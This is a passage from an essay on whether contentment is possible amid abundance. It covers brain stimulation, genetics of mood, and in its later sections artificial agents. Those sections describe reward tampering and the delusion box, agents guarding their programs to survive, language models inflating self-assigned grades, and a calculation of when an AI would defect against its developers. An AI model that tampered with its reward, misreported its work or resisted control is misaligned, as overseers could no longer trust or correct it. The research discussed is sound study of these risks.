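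Stimulation raises some patients' mood well above normal. *Hypomania with hypersexuality following bilateral anterior limb stimulation in obsessive-compulsive disorder* describes a 28-year-old man who became abnormally elated and sexually driven, particularly at 3 volts or more. The symptoms subsided when doctors lowered the voltage to 1 volt. Mind Hacks mentions a man with Parkinson's disease who grew fond of the morphine-like sensation of switching his stimulator on and off. If he had to keep switching it to get the sensation, he may have been responding to changes in the current and adapting to it when it was steady, much as people adapt to a steady income.

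"How Happy Is Too Happy?" (2012), by Matthis Synofzik, Schlaepfer and the ethicist Joseph Fins, discusses the case of a German man in his thirties who had a stimulator in the nucleus accumbens for obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. While his doctor was adjusting the device, he felt happier as the voltage rose, until the happiness became overwhelming at the highest setting. The doctor settled on a lower voltage that controlled his symptoms. The next day the man asked for a little more, so that he could feel happier over the following weeks. The doctor refused, and the man accepted this.

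His case is the closest to a person choosing his own level of *s*, and he didn't ask for the maximum. Like Stein and Ray's rats, he seems to have had a preferred level, and he didn't seem desperate to reach it. Because of the refusal, nobody learned whether the higher setting would have kept him happy or whether he would have asked for more a month later.

### What a stimulator would have to act on

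Current methods of brain stimulation have not given anyone lasting contentment on demand. Compulsive users such as Portenoy's patient got reward but also felt a powerful urge for more. Stimulation that successfully treats depression comes closer, but it may work by relieving an illness, in which case it would do little for a healthy person who felt restless in an abundant society.

A stimulator designed for contentment would first have to increase liking or baseline mood without increasing wanting. Experiments on rats suggest where it might do so. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* describes "hedonic hotspots" in the nucleus accumbens and the ventral pallidum, a region it connects to. In 2005 Susana Peciña and Berridge found that an opioid-like drug in one small part of the nucleus accumbens made rats like sugar more. In surrounding areas it made them eat more without liking the food any better.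 The hotspot was about a cubic millimetre, and Olds estimated that a moderate current reaches an area about a millimetre across. An electrode could therefore cover the hotspot, but it would be hard to avoid stimulating the surrounding tissue or fibres that merely pass through, and light or a targeted drug would be more precise.

The stimulation should also not depend on anything the user does. Like the rats in the playback experiment, she would then still have reason to eat dinner and see her friends, but only if the added feeling is moderate. If feeling has an upper limit, as Rayo and Becker assume, a very strong current would bring her to that limit whatever she did, and eating dinner would feel no better than going hungry.

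Finally, the effect would have to last. A steady current might provoke an opposing process, or the person's reference point might rise until the stimulation felt normal. Lever-pressing experiments cannot rule out either possibility. Researchers would need to follow people at a constant setting for years, regularly asking them how they felt and how much they wanted the setting changed.

If all this worked, the device would raise the woman's baseline mood, and she could be content without ever thinking about the current. The lever-pressing that made wireheading famous would play no part. The experiments therefore do not support the narrow version of the middle reading, which says that contentment in abundance requires stimulation of the reward system. The kind of stimulation that rats and people have pursued most eagerly does not seem to produce contentment.

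## Changing the baseline of mood and the range of wants

Some people, partly because of their genes, already have the high, steady mood that such a device would have to produce. Psychiatrists call the most cheerful of them hyperthymic. Pearce (2017), in *Can Biotechnology Abolish Suffering?*, describes them as energetic, productive and exceedingly happy by ordinary standards, though their mood still rises and falls with events. He proposes changing the genes that influence baseline mood to make everyone like them, and eventually much happier still.

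### Gradients of bliss

Pearce calls the result "gradients of bliss". Suppose a woman's feelings now run from −5 on a terrible day to 5 on a wonderful one. After the change, they might run from 5 to 15. Her worst days would then feel as good as her best days did before, but missing a friend's party would still feel worse than going, so she would have a reason to go. In online posts, Pearce (2026) compares this to lovemaking, which has peaks and dips but is pleasant throughout.

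He prefers this to constant maximum pleasure because a person whose feelings never varied would learn nothing from them about her surroundings. He argues that intelligent behaviour depends on feelings differing between better and worse outcomes, whatever their overall level. Some people with lifelong depression already feel only degrees of misery, and most people feel a mixture of pleasure and pain. Feelings that varied only in their degree of pleasure could carry the same information. Under this arrangement, someone who prefers Mozart to Beethoven would still prefer Mozart.

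Andrés Gómez-Emilsson, who studies consciousness, worries that even a person with varied pleasures could get stuck in one of them. His essay *Wireheading Done Right* distinguishes three kinds of euphoria. The fast kind comes with exercise, stimulants or anticipation, the slow kind with massage, hugs or opioids, and the spiritual kind with a changed view of life as a whole. Fast euphoria is the most dangerous to switch on at will, because it makes people want to continue whatever they are doing. He mentions methamphetamine users who repeat a single task for tens of hours.

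His remedy is a cycle in which each kind of euphoria temporarily weakens itself and makes the next kind easier to reach. Hunger and tiredness already take turns in much this way. Two imaginary people, Link and Leona, wake up full of drive, spend the afternoon in creative and dreamlike states, and relax deeply at night. Each pleasure still fades, but another pleasure follows it instead of a neutral mood.

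Gómez-Emilsson has some evidence that moods lead to one another in regular patterns. He analysed reports from a social network whose users picked their current mood from 176 words. "Hopeful" and "relieved" often came between depressed moods and good ones, and people who felt "blessed" or "loved" tended to stay in good moods unusually long. This doesn't show that anyone could change the patterns, and he expects the research to cost billions of dollars.

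### What a constant shift does to choices

Reinforcement learning makes Pearce's point about differences exact, at least for a life that never ends. Suppose an agent receives a reward every day and discounts later rewards by the factor γ, as before. If every reward rises by *b*, the value of every option rises by

*b* + γ*b* + γ²*b* + … = *b*/(1 − γ).

With *b* = 1 and γ = 0.9, the value of every option rises by 10. If gardening brings a reward of 2 a day for ever and watching television brings 1, their values rise from 20 and 10 to 30 and 20. Gardening is still worth 10 more, so the agent behaves exactly as before. If its rewards are what it feels, every day feels better.

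The result fails when the agent's choices affect how long the rewards last. Suppose an agent in a maze gets a reward of -1 at every step until it leaves, and 0 after that. If the exit is three steps away, leaving gives it a total of -(1 + 0.9 + 0.81) = -2.71, while wandering forever gives it -10, so it leaves. If the designer adds 2 to the reward for every step in the maze, the totals become 2.71 and 10, so the agent never leaves. The designer could prevent this by also adding 2 to the reward for every step after the exit.

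A living creature gets no reward after it dies, so a higher baseline would make a far-sighted one more careful. Suppose a climb offers the woman 1 unit of thrill and a 5 per cent chance of dying. If the rest of her life is worth 10 units, her expected loss is 0.5 and she climbs. If her mood rises by 2 units every day, with γ still at 0.9, the rest of her life is worth 30. Her expected loss is then 1.5, so she stays at home. That caution might suit an abundant society, but it could make a wild animal miss chances to mate.

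A limit on how good she can feel would also narrow the differences between her experiences, as it would with a very strong current. Suppose the limit is 10, dinner alone feels like 4 and dinner with friends feels like 8. Raising both by 5 gives 9 and 10, because 13 is above the limit, so the gap shrinks from 4 to 1. Pearce's proposal therefore has to raise the highest possible mood as well as the lowest, or make people more sensitive to small differences. He seems to accept this, since he writes of physically amplifying the brain's reward centres.

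### How much baselines already differ

Twin studies can estimate how much genes contribute to differences in well-being. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins about half of those that vary, so if genes matter, identical twins should be more alike. *Happiness Is a Stochastic Phenomenon* (Lykken and Tellegen, 1996) reports the results of a well-being questionnaire given to several thousand middle-aged twins. Among twins raised together, the correlation between scores was 0.44 for identical pairs and 0.08 for fraternal pairs. Identical twins raised apart were at least as alike, with a correlation of 0.52. Income, education, marriage and religious commitment each accounted for no more than about 3 per cent of the differences in well-being.

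Lykken and Tellegen retested some of the twins up to ten years later. One identical twin's first score predicted the other's later score about 80 per cent as well as it predicted the first twin's own later score. They concluded that genes account for nearly 80 per cent of the differences between people in the stable part of well-being.

Later estimates for well-being measured on a single occasion are somewhat lower. Bartels (2015), in *Genetics of Wellbeing and Its Components*, combined ten studies of almost 56,000 people and found that genes accounted for 36 per cent of the differences in well-being and 32 per cent of the differences in life satisfaction. The World Happiness Report (2022) cites both this analysis and another, of 13 studies, that found 40 per cent. Estimates from single studies had ranged from 0 to 64 per cent, so the averages are more reliable than any one of them.

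Røysamb, Nes and colleagues (2018), in *Genetics, personality and wellbeing*, studied 1,516 Norwegian twins aged 50 to 65 and found that about two-thirds of the genetic influence on life satisfaction was shared with personality. The most important traits were tendencies towards anxiety, depression, activity and positive emotion. The paper also cites studies that followed people over time, in which changes in well-being came mostly from the environment.

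These percentages don't measure how far a change in everyone's circumstances could raise mood. Height is even more heritable, yet Dutch men are nearly 20 centimetres taller today than in the middle of the nineteenth century, mostly because of better food and health. This makes height a more encouraging comparison than Lykken and Tellegen intended when they wrote that trying to be happier might be as futile as trying to be taller, a remark Lykken later regretted.

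Twin studies usually compare people within one country, so they also miss the effects of whatever everyone there has in common. *Worldwide Well-Being* (Røysamb et al., 2023) simulated twins in 157 countries, using each country's actual average well-being. In the simulation, genes accounted for about 31 per cent of the differences in well-being worldwide. Shared surroundings, which had seemed to hardly matter, accounted for 16 to 23 per cent. A society's conditions can apparently make a lasting difference, which counts against the weak reading of the claim.

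The spread in people's baseline moods is important to the middle reading because it shows that natural selection has not forced everyone down to the same uncomfortable level.

### Jo Cameron

The best-known example of an unusually untroubled temperament is a Scottish woman whom doctors noticed because surgery did not hurt her. *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient* (Habib, Okorokov et al., 2019) reports that at 66 she had a bone at the base of her thumb removed. This operation is normally very painful afterwards, but she needed nothing stronger than paracetamol once the anaesthetic wore off. A year earlier she had needed a hip replacement, although the worn-out joint had never hurt.

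She scored zero on standard questionnaires for anxiety and depression. She said she never panicked, even in a recent road accident, and Habib and colleagues describe her as talkative, happy and optimistic. She has since spoken publicly under her own name, Jo Cameron.

Her body has too little working FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, which acts on the same receptors as cannabis. Her blood contained about 70 per cent more anandamide than that of four people tested for comparison. She carries a common variant that weakens the FAAH gene, and she lacks a stretch of DNA in a neighbouring gene, FAAH-OUT, that normally helps to keep FAAH switched on. *Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity* (Mikaeili, Habib and colleagues, 2023) reports that cutting the same stretch out of human kidney cells reduced the FAAH gene's output by about half.

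Cameron's condition also makes injuries easy for her to miss. She has often smelled her own flesh burning before she realised she was hurt, and she has scars on her arms and the backs of her hands. She also forgets words in the middle of sentences and loses her keys, which may be another effect of the mutations, since mice without working FAAH can have poor short-term memory.

Her case shows that a person can be free of anxiety and depression and still marry, raise two children and stay active into old age. It doesn't show how intense her pleasures are, because a zero on those questionnaires means only that she reported no symptoms. With one such patient, nobody can say how much of her cheerfulness comes from the mutations. Pearce suspects that other extremely happy people remain undiscovered because, like her, they assume their mood is normal.

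He thinks that people could keep "functional analogues" of pain and anxiety, which would guide them without hurting. The surgeon Paul Brand tried to build a substitute for pain for leprosy patients who had lost the feeling in their hands and feet. He gave some of them gloves and socks with pressure sensors, but they ignored the warning sounds and lights, as he recalls in *The Gift Nobody Wants* (1993), written with Philip Yancey. When his team tried electric shocks, patients switched the device off before doing something that would trigger one. A steep drop from great pleasure to mild pleasure might be harder to ignore than a buzzer, but nobody has tested this. In an abundant society, a machine could remove the danger itself, for example by turning off a hot stove.

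### Why selection has not raised the baseline further

If a higher baseline mood is better, why have people not already evolved one? Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, recommend asking this of any proposed improvement to human beings. Evolution has produced brains far beyond anything engineers can build, so a proposal to do better needs an explanation of why evolution did not get there first. The paper describes three kinds of explanation that would be good enough.

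Conditions may have changed since the trait evolved, because people now live very differently from the hunter-gatherers whom selection shaped. Adapting the trait to these new conditions may be much easier than designing it from scratch, just as it is much easier to fit a car with new wheels for icy roads than to design a car. Food, for example, is more plentiful now. The brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's weight and uses about 20 per cent of its energy, and *Wireheading Done Right* suggests that constant high spirits would have used more calories than our ancestors could spare. This is plausible for the restless activity that often goes with high spirits, but there is little reason to think that joy itself burns more energy than worry.

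Danger is a more convincing example. Suppose that running from a rustle in the grass uses 200 calories, and that staying when the rustle is a lion does harm equivalent to losing 20,000. Running is then the better choice whenever the chance of a lion is above 1 per cent, although up to 99 of every 100 such alarms will be false. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse calls this the smoke-detector principle. It explains why anxiety is so common and so often useless, and why an abundant society, where such dangers are rare, could manage with much less of it. But some danger remains even in rich countries. William Lee and colleagues (2006) followed British people born in 1946 and found that those whom teachers had rated as anxious at 13 were less likely to die in an accident before they were 25.

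Another explanation is that people want something different from what selection favors. Selection favors traits that lead to more descendants, however those descendants feel. Bostrom and Sandberg illustrate this with a mediocre technician who could never design a BMW but could turn one into a crude device for collecting rain.

For mood, the constant-shift argument strengthens this explanation. If raising *b* left every choice unchanged, it wouldn't affect the number of descendants, so selection would have nothing to act on. Chance and the side effects of other genes would then set the baseline, which could well be pleasant. The middle reading holds only if selection rules out a pleasant baseline, which it couldn't do if this argument is right.

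Where the baseline does affect behaviour, selection could push it up as easily as down. In "Why People Are in a Generally Good Mood" (2015), Ed Diener and colleagues argue that a mildly positive mood helped our ancestors, because people who feel good tend to be more sociable, healthier and readier to explore. If they are right, selection has already raised the baseline somewhat, which partly answers Bostrom and Sandberg's question. Espen Røysamb, lead author of the Norwegian twin study, told Science Norway that it is "simply human" to be quite happy ("What makes us happy?").

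Genetic engineering may let people change mood more precisely than evolution has. Many genes influence mood, and most of them do other things too, so a mutation that lifts mood may also make a person forgetful and prone to burns. A genetic engineer might be able to keep the cheerfulness without the side effects. Pearce lists about a dozen genes whose modification could make unpleasant experience trivial, though he calls their overlapping effects a huge challenge.

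Progress so far gives little support to this last explanation. Røysamb and colleagues cite a search of the genomes of almost 300,000 people that found only three places credibly linked to well-being, and these explained very little of the variation. Drug companies have spent two decades trying to block FAAH, and Mikaeili and colleagues note that none of the drugs has reached the clinic. One caused a fatal brain reaction in a trial, apparently by acting on something other than FAAH.

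### A creature that abundance could content

Raising the baseline of mood may not be enough for contentment. People in a manic episode can feel wonderful but be unable to sit still, and a woman with a very high baseline could be blissfully obsessed with becoming mayor. Pearce considers rewriting people's wants optional, though he would like it to happen. He complains that even universities have status contests with many losers.

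The earlier findings on rivalry, boredom and appetite suggest which traits a creature would need to be content if machines supplied all its goods. Each trait in the table already exists somewhere.

| Trait | Why it helps in abundance | Where it already occurs |
|---|---|---|
| A pleasant baseline mood | The creature feels good after the novelty of plenty has faded | Hyperthymic people |
| Material wants that a finite supply satisfies | Machines can meet them completely | Thirst in animals; the many people who say that a few million dollars would buy their ideal life |
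| Pleasures that renew themselves | The same supplies go on giving enjoyment | Hunger and sleep |
| Little concern for rank | Nobody has to lose for it to be content | Muriqui monkeys; people who would accept the lowest pay around if it were higher than their present pay |
| Enjoyment of play | It has something to do when nothing needs doing | Mice on running wheels; people who play chess or sing in choirs |

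Indifference to rank seems the hardest trait to reconcile with natural selection. Northern muriquis, large Brazilian monkeys, come close to it. The anthropologist Karen Strier, who has studied them since the 1980s, found that males rarely fight or threaten one another over mates and often wait near one another for a turn. They still compete to leave offspring, but much of that competition is between their sperm and need not trouble the males.

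Play is easier to find. Johanna Meijer and Yuri Robbers (2014) left running wheels outdoors in the Netherlands for wild mice to use or ignore. The mice ran for about as long at a time as caged mice do, and some kept coming to run after the researchers stopped putting out food, though the wheels served no purpose that the mice could have known about.

These examples come from different animals, but a rough calculation suggests that some humans probably combine all five traits. Even one such person would make the middle reading false. Suppose that a tenth of people have each trait strongly enough and that the traits are independent. One person in 100,000 would then have all five, which is about 80,000 people alive today. If a third of people have each trait, the number is over 30 million. The traits could also work against one another, since a person who cares nothing for rank might be listless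 in other ways, but energy and good mood tend to go together in the Norwegian twins.

The list leaves the creature's ability to want things in place. Pearce warns against a genetic change that increased liking and abolished wanting, because the creature would enjoy life but have no motive to do anything. Such a creature would meet the definition of contentment, and machines could keep it alive, though whether anyone should make one is a separate moral question.

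### Made or manipulated

Suppose two girls with the same genes grow up in the abundant society, and both have all five traits. One got her genes by chance, and a laboratory edited the other's embryo to match. Both are content. They enjoy the same dinners and games, and neither cares who is mayor. In the broad sense of hedonic manipulation, the laboratory manipulated only the second girl's feelings. If the first girl is possible, manipulation is only one way to arrive at the right settings, and the middle reading is false.

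The second girl's case is less clear than it looks, because an embryo has no feelings to change. But the same embryo would otherwise have grown into someone who felt differently, and the laboratory intended the difference, so "manipulated" seems fair. A June 2026 *Nature* report on the first precise edits to human embryos, which Pearce quotes, describes the method as far from ready for the clinic.

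Parents who choose between embryos can have a more cheerful child without altering anyone, because they decide only which child will be born. At present the gain would be small. If a genetic score captured 1 per cent of the variation in mood, the best-scoring of five embryos would be expected to grow up less than a tenth of a standard deviation happier than the average of the five. If the score captured all the genetic variation, and heritability were 36 per cent, the expected gain would be about half a standard deviation.

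There is no such doubt about a restless adult. If the woman in the abundant society was born with a low baseline mood and a craving to be first, she already has feelings of her own, and a drug or gene therapy that made her content would change them.

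## Artificial agents that can have enough

Engineers who build an artificial agent from scratch have no existing feelings to change. They write its reward function, the rule that scores each outcome and from which the agent learns what to do. They do not have to copy the incentives that natural selection gave animals. A heating controller set to 20 degrees, for example, does not raise its target once the room reaches that temperature.

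Engineers can also design agents to be restless. An agent rewarded for standing at the exit of a maze will stay there for good once it has learned the way out. Gershman regards this as a fault because he wants agents that master one goal after another. His surprise-based rule would make the agent look for a new maze. Two agents could have the same kind of body and differ only in this rule.

Neither rule settles whether an agent feels anything. A reward is only a number, and a 1 need not feel better than a 0. Contentment has two parts, the lack of a strong urge and a good feeling. Researchers can look for the first in behaviour, since an agent is at rest if it has stopped acting to get more of what it pursues. The second is much harder to test, because an agent can be at rest and feel nothing, as is presumably true of a heating controller in a warm room.

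### The delusion box

The quickest way for an agent to get all the reward it could want might be to fake it. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) imagined a "delusion box", a device between the agent and the world that can rewrite what the agent observes. The box at first passes everything through unchanged, but the agent can program it to show anything, including a perfect score. The table gives their conclusions about four idealised agents with unlimited computing power.

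| Agent | What it maximises | Keeps using the box? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | A reward between 0 and 1 that arrives with its observations | Yes | The box can show a reward of 1 at every step |
| Goal-seeking | Observations of a reached goal, the sooner the better | Yes | The box can show them sooner than real work can |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Yes | The box can repeat an easy pattern |
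| Knowledge-seeking | Information about its surroundings | No | Its own program can't teach it about the world behind the box |

The reward-seeking agent does not need to be certain that the box exists to try it. Suppose it assigns probability *P* to the box existing and expects an average reward *r* from honest work if the box exists. Trying the box is worth at least *P*. Honest work is worth at most *Pr* + (1 − *P*), even if it would earn the full reward of 1 in a world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box if *P* exceeds 1/(2 − *r*), and may use it at lower probabilities. If *r* is 0.5, this threshold is two-thirds.

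Ring and Orseau also considered surroundings that could rewrite the agent's program. Once the agent has fixed its reward at 1, it can lose reward only if its program changes, so its only remaining task is to protect that program. In the simplified case they analysed, the best reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like one that aims only to survive. It can defend itself because it falsifies only the reward and still sees the rest of the world clearly, unlike many drug users. Unlike some rats at the lever, which neglected their food, this agent would guard its power supply.

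### Judging changes by present goals

Other researchers tried to remove the incentive to wirehead by changing what the agent evaluates. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) gives the example of a chess program. If the program maximises the reward its sensors report and is clever enough, it will alter the sensors. If it maximises a utility function, which assigns a number to each state of the world, a false report of victory gains it nothing because the pieces on the board have not moved. The paper compares this with the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, a hypothetical device that offers its user any pleasant delusion. The reward maximiser would enter the machine, but the utility maximiser would not.

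An agent might also rewrite its own utility function. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard showed that an agent does not do this if it rates every proposed change by its current utility function and makes only strict improvements. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) adds that the agent must foresee how a change would affect its later choices.

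The drawback is that somebody has to write the utility function, which is easy for chess and very hard for a goal such as making people happy. Everitt and Hutter therefore proposed an agent that treats reward as evidence about a goal it does not yet fully know. They add a rule about which actions it may take:

*B*(*r* | *s*) = *C*(*r* | *s*).

Here *B* is the probability that the agent will observe reward *r* in state *s*, and *C* is the probability that the true goal assigns *r* to that state. *B* and *C* must be equal in every state that an action might lead to.

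Suppose the chess program is unsure whether a final position counts as a win, and puts the chance at 50 per cent. If it plays honestly, it expects its sensors to report a win with the same probability, so it may go ahead and learn from the report. If it plans to rewire the sensors first, it is almost certain they will report a win, but it still gives the position only a 50 per cent chance of being one. Because these probabilities differ, the rule forbids the plan. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk in a fridge. Deciding to open the door should not change anyone's estimate of whether there is milk inside, though seeing milk should. Holding up a picture of milk while opening the door would break the rule.

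They prove that an agent following this rule cares only about the state of the world, as judged by its current beliefs about the goal. Without the rule, their agent would be no better than an ordinary reward-seeker. The proof covers a single action and assumes that the agent's two sets of beliefs agree at the start. They leave open how designers could reliably arrange that agreement.

Tomasik says the two kinds of agent differ in when they evaluate a change. An agent that uses the standards it will have afterwards can rewrite those standards to get a perfect score, while one that evaluates the change beforehand sees that it will set back its present goals. He imagines a parent whose utility is her own happiness plus half the happiness of each of her two children. If all three are at 6, her total is 12. A machine might raise her own happiness to 10 and convince her that the children were fine,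 but if they fell to 1 each for lack of care, her total would be 11. She therefore refuses to enter the machine, even though she would be perfectly satisfied once inside.

Tomasik concludes that wireheading may be fairly uncommon, because simple agents don't know how to do it and clever ones would not want to. Simple agents could still stumble into it, like a light-seeking robot that presses itself against a bulb forever. He calls the argument speculative. The argument also depends on clever agents having goals about the outside world, which training by reward does not guarantee.

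If he is right, an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible would refuse to edit itself to be satisfied with ten, although it could, because the edit would lead to fewer paperclips. Judging changes by its present goal protects the agent from delusion but also prevents it from learning to have enough. Its designers would have to give it a satiable goal at the start or change its goal later.

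### Fooling the measure and altering the signal

An agent can also collect undeserved reward without touching the reward signal. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) compares both ways of cheating in a small simulated world where an agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square. The agent has three artificial needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. The needs grow with time, and relieving them brings reward.

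One way to cheat, which Metoyer calls farming, is to drop the key and pick it up again repeatedly, because each pick-up relieves a need. The reward signal works as designed, but it is a poor measure of progress towards the goal. The other way is to press a button that sets all three needs to zero. Only this is wireheading, because it alters the input to the reward function.

None of the agents farmed when the needs grew slowly and there was no button, but 18 of 20 did when the needs grew about five times as fast. Farming was a bad strategy even by the agents' own reward, because the other two needs stayed near their maximum, and similar agents ended up with a negative total reward.

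In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025), Africa and Ting tested language models that grade their own work. They treat wireheading as a special case of reward hacking, which means exploiting a flawed reward. Their example of ordinary reward hacking is a robot gripper that learned to hover between a camera and an object, so that it seemed to have grasped the object. This example is close to wireheading, since blocking a camera is similar to tampering with a sensor. Designers can fix ordinary reward hacking by choosing a better measure, but an agent that controls its own measurement can defeat any measure they choose.

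Africa and Ting trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to sort film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles in one sentence. In one version of the training, the reward was an outside score for the answer. In another, the model also graded itself, but the grade had no effect. In the third, the reward was the grade the model gave itself.

A short proof shows why the third version should favour inflated grades. If an honest attempt earns at most 0.8 on average and a top grade always earns 1, the model loses an average of at least 0.2 in each honest round and cannot recover it later. In the summarising task, Llama's reward rose to about 0.95, as expected, while its outside score stayed at about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 when the reward came from outside. The average gap between grade and score was about 0.92 for summaries but only 0.20 for film reviews,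 where a right answer is easier to recognise. Mistral also inflated its grades in arithmetic but still got about three-quarters of the answers right.

The models also overrated their summaries by about 0.55 when the grades had no effect, so more than half of the inflation may have been overconfidence. The rest is hardly surprising, because nothing in the third version rewarded a good answer. The result shows that small models will give themselves a higher reward when their designers let them set it, but not that they would tamper with a reward that was protected from them.

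This training method changes a model only when its reward differs from the recent average. Once every reward is close to 1, so is the average, and the changes shrink to almost nothing. This happens because the training program has little left to correct, and it isn't evidence that the model is satisfied.

### Why a limit does not bring rest

A satiable goal seems an obvious way to stop an agent from wanting more. Let its utility be

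min(*x*, *k*),

the smaller of what it has, *x*, and a limit, *k*. An agent that wants charged batteries up to a limit of 100 gains nothing from the 101st.

But the agent can rarely be certain that it has 100. Suppose it sees a 1 per cent chance that a fire will destroy its store, so its expected utility is 99. A second store that cuts the risk of losing everything to 0.1 per cent would raise this to 99.9. A third that cuts it to 0.01 per cent would add another 0.09. The gains shrink but never reach zero, so the agent keeps building and guarding stores. Bostrom made the same point in *Superintelligence* (2014) about an AI that wants exactly a million paperclips and never stops checking that it has them.

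Rest requires something else, such as a penalty for acting. If building each new store subtracts 0.1 units of utility, the agent builds the second, which adds 0.9, and then stops, because the third would add only 0.09. With a penalty of 0.001, it would build two more before stopping. People seem to work roughly this way. The woman in the abundant society doesn't check her pantry every hour, partly because checking is a nuisance.

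Metoyer's experiment shows another way a limit can fail to work as hoped. It uses Keramati and Gutkin's model, in which an agent earns reward when its drive falls and loses reward when its drive rises. Each of the three needs starts at 0.5, and the drive is the sum of their squares, 0.75. If the agent lowers the drive to 0.25, it earns 0.5. If the needs then grow until the drive is 0.45, it loses 0.2. Pressing the button then brings the drive to zero and earns 0.45. The total is 0.75, equal to the starting drive, and no sequence of actions can earn more than that from the needs. Solving the task brings a separate reward, so the best strategy is to press the button once or twice and then reach the goal, for a total of at least 1.46.

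The agents did not find this strategy. With the button, they solved the task in only 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second task, they succeeded in 0 of 20 runs with the button and 20 of 20 without it. When they had the button, their needs stayed close to zero and their actions close to random until time ran out. Metoyer says it is safer to describe them as failing to learn the task than as learning to tamper. One plausible reason is that the button let the agent get relief anywhere, whereas without it relief came from keys and doors, which lead towards the goal.

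In one set of runs, Metoyer also added a penalty for pressing the button. With no penalty, 1 agent in 20 solved the task. With a penalty of 0.01 per press, 3 did, and with 0.1 all 20 did, although he had predicted that 0.1 would be too low. These were tiny worlds with hand-made needs and a single learning method, so the right penalty would differ elsewhere. The agents kept moving about aimlessly even when their needs were almost fully met, which counts against calling them contented and shows that a learning agent with low need doesn't necessarily rest.

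### Giving an AI what it cheaply wants

Hunger is a selfish want, but people who have enough to eat are rarely dangerous because of it. Almost anyone would steal to avoid starving, so societies that want to be stable try to ensure that nobody has to. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) extends this analogy to AI systems. Training may give a system wants that its developers never intended, and some of these might take very little to satisfy. Refusing to satisfy them gives the system a needless reason to work against its developers.

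Among the things that are easy to give an AI system, it is most likely to want a high score. If it wants graders to rate its work highly, developers can record the highest rating. If it instead wants its training to reinforce what it did, they could calculate the change to the model that a top score would produce and never use the changed copy. They would give the system what it wants whenever they had not caught it undermining their control, perhaps with a small bonus for good work.

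To find out what a system wants, developers would offer it choices between a guaranteed payment and a gamble on real tasks. The gamble might give a 95 per cent chance of whatever cheap thing the system wants most, and otherwise some neutral outcome. Developers would adjust the payment until the system was indifferent between the two. The payment would then be worth about 95 per cent as much to the system as the thing it wants most. They would repeat this on different tasks and keep every promise they made, even in tests. The method works only for wants that arise afresh with each task. If a system wants its developers to keep a copy of it for ever, they can't honestly try out different payments, because they will either keep the copy or not.

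Whether the system continues to cooperate then depends on three numbers. Let *s* be the fraction of its maximum that it gets by cooperating, *t* its confidence that developers will keep their promise, and *p* its chance of success if it tries to seize what it wants. If failure gets it nothing, defection pays only when

*p* > *s* × *t*.

Suppose the system is promised 95 per cent of its maximum for cooperating and estimates a 90 per cent chance that the promise will be kept. Defecting has a higher expected value only if its chance of success exceeds 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5 per cent. If the promise were only 30 per cent of the maximum, this threshold would fall to 27 per cent. Trust matters as much as the size of the promise. If the system estimated only a 50 per cent chance of receiving the promised 95 per cent, the threshold would be 47.5 per cent.

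Redwood Research does not present this as a permanent solution, and its essay contains most of the objections to it. The most serious is that the system may also have ambitious goals, such as long-term power, that no small reward can satisfy. If nine-tenths of its motivation were a wish for high scores and one-tenth a wish for power, satisfying the wish for high scores could leave it acting almost entirely on the wish for power. Developers would need to be fairly sure that the system had no worse goals, which is harder than finding the wants that are easy to satisfy.

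The system may also disbelieve the promise. Developers control most of what it knows, so it could suspect them of planting the belief that they have always kept their promises. A system much more capable than its developers might also put its chance of success above any threshold they could set.

Another worry is that guaranteed rewards would reduce effort. A programming system that has failed its tests ten times might keep trying because it wants the score, but give up if the score is already guaranteed. Developers could train it to work hard anyway, but the essay warns that this might cause "hedonic adaptation", after which easily provided rewards would no longer satisfy it. Training that rewards only systems that keep striving may favour a moving standard of satisfaction, as natural selection is said to have done in the squirrel's case. Designers can choose the reward function, but they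 have less control over what a system comes to want if they also require it never to slacken.

Satisfying a system does not inevitably reduce its effort. If a system mostly wants to help and cheats only because it also wants high scores, satisfying its want for high scores could leave it free to do honest work, especially on research that people can't easily check. Similarly, a hungry dog obeys better when the trainer controls the food, but a dog that has already eaten is more useful when it is out of sight and there are scraps on the ground.

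Nobody has yet shown that current systems have wants of this kind that payment could satisfy. The essay's author made a simplified offer to the language model Claude Opus 4.6, with a charitable donation as payment. The model reluctantly chose the donation in one of two attempts and declined to choose in the other. Both times, it denied having the kind of preferences the essay describes. The author doubts that such denials mean much, since a model may have learned that developers disapprove of hidden wants.

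### States that resemble contentment

A model that stopped seeking more might still feel nothing. *On the possibility of deep alignment* (Kiefer, 2025) argues that agents simulated on digital computers have no real motivation. In a living body, Kiefer says, small physical fluctuations help produce action, and an organism's wants are stable patterns in that activity. A digital computer has to suppress such fluctuations because its program must run the same way whatever the individual electrons do. The program's goal is a rule imposed from outside, and the hardware contributes no drive of its own. Kiefer thinks this explains wireheading, because an agent governed by a single number has no reason to refuse any means of improving that number.

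He accepts that goals with a set point, like thirst, are safer than goals without a limit, but he thinks the form of the goal is a side issue. He cares more that living things can revise even deep drives, as when people meditate or unlearn an innate fear.

If Kiefer is right, a digital agent could be at rest but never content. His argument that physical fluctuations contribute to motivation in brains is plausible, but it does not show that wanting is impossible without them. An agent that judges its options by its present goals also has grounds for refusing to fake its reward, whatever its hardware. Kiefer also holds that genuine agents have a built-in tendency towards variety and exploration, which suggests that they could never rest for long, even amid abundance. Yet his ideal agent resembles a Zen practitioner who clings to no particular desire, which sounds much like contentment.

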